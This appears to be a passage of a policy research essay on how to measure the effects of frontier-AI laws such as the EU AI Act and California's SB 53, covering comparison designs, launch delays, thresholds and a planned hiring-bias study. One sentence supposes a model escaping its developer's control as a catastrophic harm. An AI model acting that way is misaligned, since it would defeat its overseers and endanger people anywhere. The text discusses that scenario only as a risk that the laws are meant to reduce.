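American policy can also change which AI models people in other countries can use. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Mythos, the most powerful model from the American developer Anthropic. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*, an editorial in a financial trade magazine, reports that the controls technically applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic nevertheless suspended Fable, the public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, for all users, including those in the United States. It said it had to do so "to ensure compliance".

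The controls caused foreign and American users to lose all access to the model at the same moment, so a researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly estimate that the controls had no effect on access.

During Italy's block on ChatGPT, OpenAI could use internet addresses to block users in Italy without blocking users in France. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality, and millions of foreign nationals live in the United States. That is probably why Anthropic could not limit the suspension to the people the controls covered. Whether a rule leaves a usable comparison group can therefore depend on whether a company can tell whom the rule covers.

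### Who published safety frameworks, and when

A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. California's law requires large developers to publish one, so the number of published frameworks seems a natural measure of the law's success. But most of the large developers published theirs long before any law required it:

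| Date | Companies and voluntary commitments | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks by the next summit | The EU adopts the AI Act |
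| August 2024 | | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish frameworks and xAI publishes a draft, around the time of the next summit, in Paris | |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes a final version | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| January 2026 | | California's law takes effect |

Three of these seven companies had published a framework by August 2024. The other four, if xAI's draft counts, published theirs in February 2025, the deadline the companies had accepted in Seoul. That was six months before the AI Act's duties began and seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. Yet someone comparing August 2024 with August 2025 could credit the four new frameworks to the AI Act, and someone comparing January 2025 with January 2026 could credit them to California's law.

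A comparison between countries would avoid this mistake only because it would show no difference between them. Anyone with an internet connection can read the frameworks, so the count rises from three to seven in every country, whether or not it has a law.

California's SB 53 states that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently. New York's law contains nearly the same sentence. Both legislatures wanted to improve the practices of the companies that lagged behind and the quality of what the others published. A count of frameworks measures neither well.

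The prospect of the laws may still have helped prompt the early frameworks. By 2023 the EU was already negotiating rules for general-purpose models, and developers may have published frameworks to prepare for regulation, to influence it, or to persuade governments that it was unnecessary. The companies also had other reasons to act, since their models were improving quickly and governments were asking about the risks at a series of international summits. The timing of the frameworks is consistent with both explanations.

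xAI's final version appeared in the same month as the EU's duties, which makes it the best candidate in the table for a direct effect of the law. But xAI had said in February that it would update the draft within three months, so it was already late.

A law can also have an effect without changing the count. Companies can abandon voluntary promises when competition gets harder. If some of the seven would have withdrawn their frameworks in 2026 but kept them because California required it, the law worked, even though the number stayed at seven. Detecting this would require knowing what the companies would have done without the law, and researchers can't learn that by comparing countries, because the same seven companies serve them all.

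Researchers could learn more from the content of the frameworks. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, including the risks of models that a company uses only internally. It also requires large developers to publish any important change within 30 days and explain the reason for it. Researchers could check which of the ten subjects each framework covered before September 2025 and which were added afterwards. If several frameworks added a section on internal use at the end of 2025, that would be reasonable evidence that the law had an effect, especially if the companies had ignored the subject for the previous two years. This test would still have the weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison, but few other causes would explain that specific addition.

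### Company decisions that reach every country

For their own reasons, developers also make decisions that affect all their markets at once. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

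Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Both decisions came within four months of the EU gaining the power to fine developers. A before-and-after study of European users would show fewer new models and more caution after August 2026, and a researcher could easily attribute these changes to the EU. American users experienced the same changes, so a comparison with the United States would remove them from the estimated effect. That is the correct result if the companies acted for the reasons they gave.

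But suppose the prospect of a European fine had made OpenAI stricter. American users would have lost the model too, so the comparison would again show no effect, this time wrongly. The evidence that could show whether this happened is inside the company, in test results, emails and meeting minutes.

The choice of comparison country can also make a company's decision look like an effect of the law. In an invented example, four important new models reach users in the EU and the United States each quarter, and another four, from Chinese developers, reach users in China. One American company then shelves a model, and the number falls to three in the EU and the United States. It stays at four in China, where OpenAI does not offer its services. The EU's law appears to have had no effect if the comparison is with the United States, but to have kept one model from Europeans if it is with China. An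 equally weighted average of the two countries gives a loss of half a model. The estimates differ because the countries are unequally exposed to a shared trend, and with so few developers, a single company's decision can cause this problem.

Chinese developers are not an independent comparison for the pace of progress either. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, an eight-month lag means a time horizon less than a quarter as long. Companies at such different stages may react differently to the same discovery or chip shortage.

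### The case against comparing countries

All of this suggests that comparing countries is the wrong method for studying frontier-AI laws, and that more data would not fix the problem. The method treats each country as a separate trial. But only a few companies make the decisions that matter most for safety, such as whether to train a model, how to test it and whether to release it, and each company decides once for the whole world.

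The harms that these laws aim to prevent also cross borders. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, or escaped its developer's control, the victims could be anywhere. A law that made such an event less likely would protect Japan as much as California, so comparing the harm in the two places would not measure the law's benefit.

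Catastrophes of this kind are also rare, so a researcher would have to study smaller incidents, and few records of those exist. Companies did not have to report critical safety incidents to California before 2026. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. States without such a law have no matching figures for comparison.

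The argument seems right for these outcomes. If a comparison between the EU and the United States found no difference, that would not be evidence about whether the AI Act had made frontier models safer, and researchers should say so before they collect the data.

### Outcomes that differ by market

The argument does not apply to outcomes that companies can vary by country, such as a model's release date, its price, the features users can switch on, and the warnings they see. When Italy lost ChatGPT and France kept it, researchers could study the consequences, although they disagreed about them. The EU's AI Office can now ask a developer to restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. If it did, and the developer complied only in Europe, this would create a similar natural experiment on a much larger scale.

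Some of the newest EU rules also suit the method. The ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for that purpose and general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent such use. Researchers could count how many of these apps remain in each country's app stores and how many victims contact police or helplines. They would have to check that the comparison countries were not banning the same apps, and that publicity about the ban had not made European victims more willing to come forward.

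A researcher can often check directly whether a company has separated its markets. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required new systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark their output as artificial, and older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A researcher could request the same picture through one connection in Paris and another in Toronto. Canada is a usable comparison for studying whether marks reduce deception if only the Paris picture carries one, but not if both do. This check can be done in an afternoon, before the researcher spends two years collecting data.

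The effects of a law that differ by market tend to be its drawbacks. If Europeans get a model two months late because its developer needs time to comply, a comparison with the United States clearly shows the delay. Suppose that during those two months the developer also repairs a flaw that criminals would have used to steal €100 million from Europeans and the same amount from Americans. Fraud then falls equally in both places, so the estimated benefit is zero. A government that relied only on such comparisons would count the full delay but none of the €200 million that its law had saved.

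## Comparing companies, models and launch dates instead of countries

Because the same few companies supply frontier models to most of the world, a law's effects may be easier to find by comparing companies or products than by comparing countries. A law may cover a large model but not a slightly smaller one, or a product sold in Dublin but not the same product in London.

### The same model in different markets

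If a law delays AI products, they should arrive later where the law applies. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7 percent reached Britain later or not at all. That makes 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was late or missing in both places. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

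Britain is a useful comparison for the AI Act because it kept the EU's data protection law after Brexit but has no AI Act. If the Act delays models, the EU's delays should have grown relative to Britain's after August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. But in the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either place. Since the EU's rate of delayed or withheld models was about 4 percentage points higher than Britain's over the whole period, someone applying difference-in-differences mechanically would conclude that the AI Act sped up releases.

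A better explanation is that delays were becoming rarer anyway. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their legal departments and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. Both changes would reduce delays most where delays had been most common. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data end before the Commission could fine developers.

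The 375 releases are also far from independent of one another. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies, and one decision by its lawyers could hold back several models at once. The result also depends on which version of a product is counted. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached Europeans 71 days late as a web app, but European programmers could build on it from the first day.

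The order in which a company enters markets can help explain a single delay. Meta released Muse, an AI agent that manages email and books appointments, in the United States on 8 September 2026. It reached Canada soon afterwards and Britain in November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026), a post on a Hungarian technology site. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December. Europeans therefore waited about three months longer than Canadians, but only 7 to 36 days longer than the British, depending on when in November Muse launched in Britain. The three-month gap could include the effects of both data protection law, which Britain shares, and Meta's habit of launching close to home first.

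Comparing launch dates across markets cannot reveal a delay that a company imposes everywhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that such a delay is more likely when a rule affects an early stage of development, such as the choice of training data. The comparison therefore suits rules about finished products better than rules about training.

### The reasons companies give

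Companies have publicly blamed EU law for several launch delays. The Washington think tank CEPA and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) describe two early cases. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) covers a later one. Euronews (2025) gives an example outside AI, the late launch of the social media app Threads.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason | Source |
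|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | Google postponed the launch | Concerns of the Irish data protection regulator | CEPA |
| Meta's Threads, 2023 | Launched on 14 December, five months after the United States | Probably privacy law, in Euronews' view | Euronews |
| Upgrades to Meta's Llama models, 2024 | Meta held them back | The Irish regulator's requests about training on Facebook and Instagram posts | Taylor Wessing |
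| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | Apple will not offer it on iPhones and iPads, and gave no date | The Digital Markets Act | ABC News |

The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple said the Commission's interpretation would force it to give any company's assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. The Commission rejected Apple's proposal for a gradual introduction over 18 months. A spokesman replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". In October, Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

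Under either account, the delay is an effect of the Digital Markets Act if Apple would have launched Siri AI in Europe without it. But if Apple is holding the product back to win concessions, the delay could end when the bargaining does, so it would be a poor measure of the law's permanent effect. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent.

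A company can also blame a law to hide an unfinished product or a decision that a market is not worth the expense. A company negotiating with a regulator, however, has an incentive to keep quiet about legal trouble. GovAI relied on public sources, so its count of 56 regulatory cases could be too high or too low. Researchers can test a company's explanation by checking whether the company also withholds the feature from devices the law does not cover, and whether competitors launched similar products under the same law.

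The law that delays a European launch may come from outside Europe. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) appeared in September, after the American export controls of June. Someone who looked only at launch dates could easily blame the AI Act for the three-month gap.

Surveys of companies are weaker evidence than launch dates. In *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (FII Institute, 2026), an essay critical of the AI Act, two DLA Piper lawyers cite a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms. Nearly 60 percent of the developers surveyed in the EU and Britain reported launch delays. The essay does not name the survey or give a figure for American developers, who also miss deadlines. Trade groups often commission such surveys to influence a law, and respondents usually know which answer would help.

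The 60 percent figure is consistent with GovAI's 11 percent, even if we ignore that the first covers developers' own launches and the second covers frontier models. If each launch has an 11 percent chance of delay, a firm with eight launches has a 61 percent chance of at least one delay ($1-0.89^8$). A survey that asks whether a firm has *ever* had a delay will therefore produce a high figure even when most launches are on time.

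### Models just above and below a threshold

Some duties apply only to models or companies above a certain size. A *regression discontinuity* design compares cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. If $x$ is a model's training compute, $c$ is the threshold and $Y$ is an outcome such as the number of safety tests, then

$$\text{effect at the threshold}=\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid x]$$

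The first term is the average outcome as $x$ approaches the threshold from above, and the second is the average as $x$ approaches it from below. A jump at the threshold is probably an effect of the law if nothing else changes there and developers cannot choose which side of it they fall on.

The compute threshold is $10^{25}$ operations in the EU and $10^{26}$ in California, where later fine-tuning also counts toward the total. California's $500 million revenue threshold for the framework duty applies to the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

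Few models are close to either compute threshold. If 40 new models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{23}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, only about six would be within a factor of two of $10^{25}$, three on each side. Even if all three above the threshold had more safety testing than all three below it, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05, because there are 20 ways to choose three models from six. If one company built all three of the larger models, the comparison might show only that this company is careful. Including models within a factor of ten would give about 20 models, but some would have 100 times the compute of others.

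California's $500 million revenue threshold has even fewer cases near it. At $2 per hour for a chip that performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second, $10^{26}$ operations cost about $140 million. Few companies that can afford this have revenue close to the threshold, though a start-up with rich investors might.

Developers also rarely publish their training compute. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, any of the six models in the example could be on the wrong side of the threshold. The EU threshold is not strict either, because a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that open-source models lose their partial exemptions from the AI Act's ordinary duties once they count as a systemic risk, so for them the threshold changes more than one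 thing.

A developer could avoid the duties by stopping training at $9\times10^{24}$ operations, or by training a small model on a larger model's answers. The group below the threshold would then contain the developers most eager to avoid the law, which would spoil the comparison of safety practices. But an unusual cluster of models just below $10^{25}$, with hardly any just above, would be evidence that the law had changed what companies build.

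Launch dates provide another threshold, because general-purpose models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have two extra years to comply. Researchers could compare models that the same company released in July and September 2025. A company that rushed out a model in July to gain the extra time would spoil the comparison, so researchers should also check for an unusual number of releases that month.

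For newer models, companies already have to publish a summary of the training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AIAL, counts these summaries just after the Commission gained the power to fine developers. AIAL left out older models and reported that many more providers had submitted summaries by then. Companies have little other reason to fill in an EU template, so the law very probably caused most of these summaries. The summaries may still be of little use. AIAL mostly graded them C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, and no company had listed the websites it collected data from.

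### Companies that signed the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out ways for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Researchers could compare signatories with other developers to estimate what the code adds to the law, but not the effect of the law itself, which binds both groups.

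Companies chose whether to sign the code, which is a serious problem for the comparison. Signing changes little for a developer that already does most of what the code requires, so signatories would probably have better safety practices than non-signatories even if the code had no effect. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the American non-profit Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices, ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. All three signed the code, but they also led the previous edition.

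Comparing changes in rank removes these earlier differences. Oddly, Meta, which had refused to sign, rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh. Two companies are too few to show that promising to follow the safety chapter makes a company less safe. Ranks are also a poor measure, because xAI's fall would have lifted Meta by one place even if Meta had changed nothing.

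A better design would compare practices within each company. Researchers could list twenty practices that the code asks for and twenty similar ones that it does not mention, and record which of them each company followed before and after signing. If only the first group improved, a general rise in the company's concern for safety would be a less likely explanation. The design would fail if the practices in the code were ones that companies were already planning to adopt.

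### Share prices when the EU proposed the AI Act

Investors react to a law long before companies have to obey it. An *event study* measures this reaction by comparing a company's share price with the price that its usual relationship to the market would predict:

$$AR_{it}=R_{it}-(\alpha_i+\beta_iR_{mt})$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the whole market. The researcher estimates $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ from earlier, ordinary days. The remainder, $AR_{it}$, is the *abnormal return*. Its sum over the days around the announcement estimates how the news changed the company's value.

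*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper from August 2026, applies this method to the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster growth in AI hiring earned higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for companies working on high-risk AI and for those with earlier compliance experience. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain it. The paper attributes the higher returns to "jurisdictional capital", the experience of EU regulation that helps a company cope with new AI rules.

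This is evidence that investors expected the law to affect some companies differently from others, but not that they expected it to be good for companies in general. If the announcement lowered the value of experienced companies by 1 percent and the others by 3 percent, the experienced ones would appear to gain 2 percent even though every company had lost value. Their advantage might also come from weaker competition, which would benefit shareholders but hurt customers.

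The paper also finds that companies established in the EU and expanding in AI increased the share of their revenue from the EU when their competitors were less established there. This suggests investors were right about who would benefit, though the companies might have grown in Europe anyway.

The proposal did not yet contain separate rules for general-purpose models, so the finding provides no direct evidence about the frontier rules of 2025. The finding also depends on a single event. A draft had leaked a week before the announcement, so prices may already have reflected part of the news. Any other news that favoured companies with European experience would look like an effect of the Act. Repeating the analysis on several hundred ordinary days would show how often such a gap arises by chance, which adding more companies would not do because the same day's news could affect them all.

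### Tracing a decision through documents

A researcher can also study how one company made one decision, a method political scientists call *process tracing*. It can show whether a law caused a particular delay or safety test, but not how large the law's effect was across the industry.

The value of a document depends on how likely it would be to exist if the law had *not* been the cause. If $H$ is the claim that the law caused the decision and $E$ is the document, Bayes' rule gives

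$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a law caused a delay, and the company then blames the law in a press release. If the company would do this 90 percent of the time when the law caused the delay and 60 percent of the time when it didn't, the probability rises only to 60 percent. An internal email giving the same reason is more informative, because its writer had less to gain from blaming the law. If such an email would turn up 40 percent of the time when the law caused the delay and 4 percent of the time when it didn't, finding the email alone would raise the probability from 50 to 91 percent.

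The company must also have known about the rule before making the decision, and its earlier plans must have been different. A meeting record of a plan to "launch in all markets on 3 March", followed by legal advice on the AI Act and then a new plan without Europe, would be strong evidence. A reference to the Act in a safety policy would be much weaker evidence, because companies add legal references to things they already do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies. In December 2025 METR added references to the EU code and California's law to its own report, but this does not show that either had changed the companies' policies.

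A change is better evidence when it matches an unusual detail of a law. California allows 15 days for reporting a critical incident, while New York will allow 72 hours. If a developer shortened its internal deadline from 15 days to 72 hours in December 2026, New York's law would be the obvious explanation. The researcher should still check whether the new deadline covers safety incidents or only leaks of personal data, because GDPR also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting such leaks.

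A change that a company makes in only one jurisdiction can also help show whether policy caused it. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that the social network X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its model Grok after the Irish data protection regulator took it to court. The agreement followed the court case, addressed the regulator's complaint and covered only EU users, which a general change in X's attitude to training data would not fully explain.

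Most internal documents stay secret unless a court, a regulator or an employee reveals them. Companies choose which ones to publish, and lawyers may advise employees not to write down the real reason for a decision. Finding no email in which an employee blames the law is therefore weak evidence that the law had no influence.

### A plan for testing the EU's high-risk rules

Several frameworks for evaluating AI regulation can help in planning a study, but they do not test whether a law worked. Prabhakar and colleagues score what national policies provide on paper and tie each score to a specific provision, but state that they do not estimate outcomes. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) sorts the aims of 13 international documents into ten themes, which could help a researcher choose outcomes, though eight of the documents came from the EU. *MARLA*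 (2026) describes how regulators could pass on lessons from local trials to national and European authorities. It includes a pilot on bias with a bank, intended to illustrate the framework rather than test a law.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI are a good candidate for a proper test. The rules for software that ranks job applicants start on 2 December 2027, which leaves a year to record how the software behaves without them. The frontier rules in the EU and California have already started, so it is too late to collect new "before" data for those, and New York's frontier rules largely repeat California's.

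The main outcome could be discrimination against applicants with foreign names. Researchers would send each program thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is foreign, and compare how often it recommends applicants with foreign names and other applicants for interview. They would run the test every three months from early 2027 to the end of 2029.

The main test would compare the same 20 products in Ireland and Britain. Employers in both countries use English CVs, and Britain has no law equivalent to the EU's. A second test would use products sold in Australia but not in the EU. If discrimination fell equally in Ireland and Britain but not in the Australian products, developers probably applied the European changes everywhere. American products would be less suitable, because New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023.

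Researchers would run the same test on an outcome the law should not affect, such as the quality of answers that the same developers' customer-service chatbots give to people with foreign names. If the chatbots improved as much as the hiring software, and only in Ireland, something other than the high-risk rules would be the likely cause. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) used a similar check in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, which studied whether laws on transferring personal data changed where companies opened data centres. They found no effect on cryptocurrency data centres, which those laws do not concern.

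The researchers should publish a protocol before December 2027 that names the products, the start date and the unit of measurement. It should also settle several awkward cases in advance:

- Software already on the market is exempt unless its developer changes the design significantly. The study should keep all 20 products in the main analysis, so that a developer cannot drop out by leaving its software unchanged.
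- If a developer withdraws a biased product from Ireland, the average gap will fall. The study should report withdrawals separately and give the result with and without those products.
- Some developers prepared for the original deadline of August 2026. The study will miss any improvement they made before 2027, so it measures only what changes after that.
- If the EU postpones the rules again, the main analysis should use the new date. A change at the old date would suggest early preparation or an unrelated cause.

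The protocol also has to define "no effect". Suppose the researchers decide that a reduction of less than 2 percentage points in the gap is too small to matter. They should conclude that the law had no meaningful effect only if the whole 95 percent interval lies between −2 and 2. If the change in Ireland minus the change in Britain typically varies by 3 points from product to product, ten products give a margin of about 2.1 points, so the study could never reach that conclusion. With 20 products, the margin is about 1.4 points, and three invented results show how to read it:

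| Extra fall in the gap in Ireland | 95 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 points | 2.6 to 5.4 | A reduction large enough to matter |
| 0.3 points | −1.1 to 1.7 | No meaningful difference between Ireland and Britain |
| 1.2 points | −0.2 to 2.6 | Inconclusive |

The second result would count as no effect of the law only if the British products had improved no more than the Australian ones. If they had improved more, the researchers should compare the Irish products directly with the Australian ones, and they should write this rule into the protocol before anyone has seen the data.
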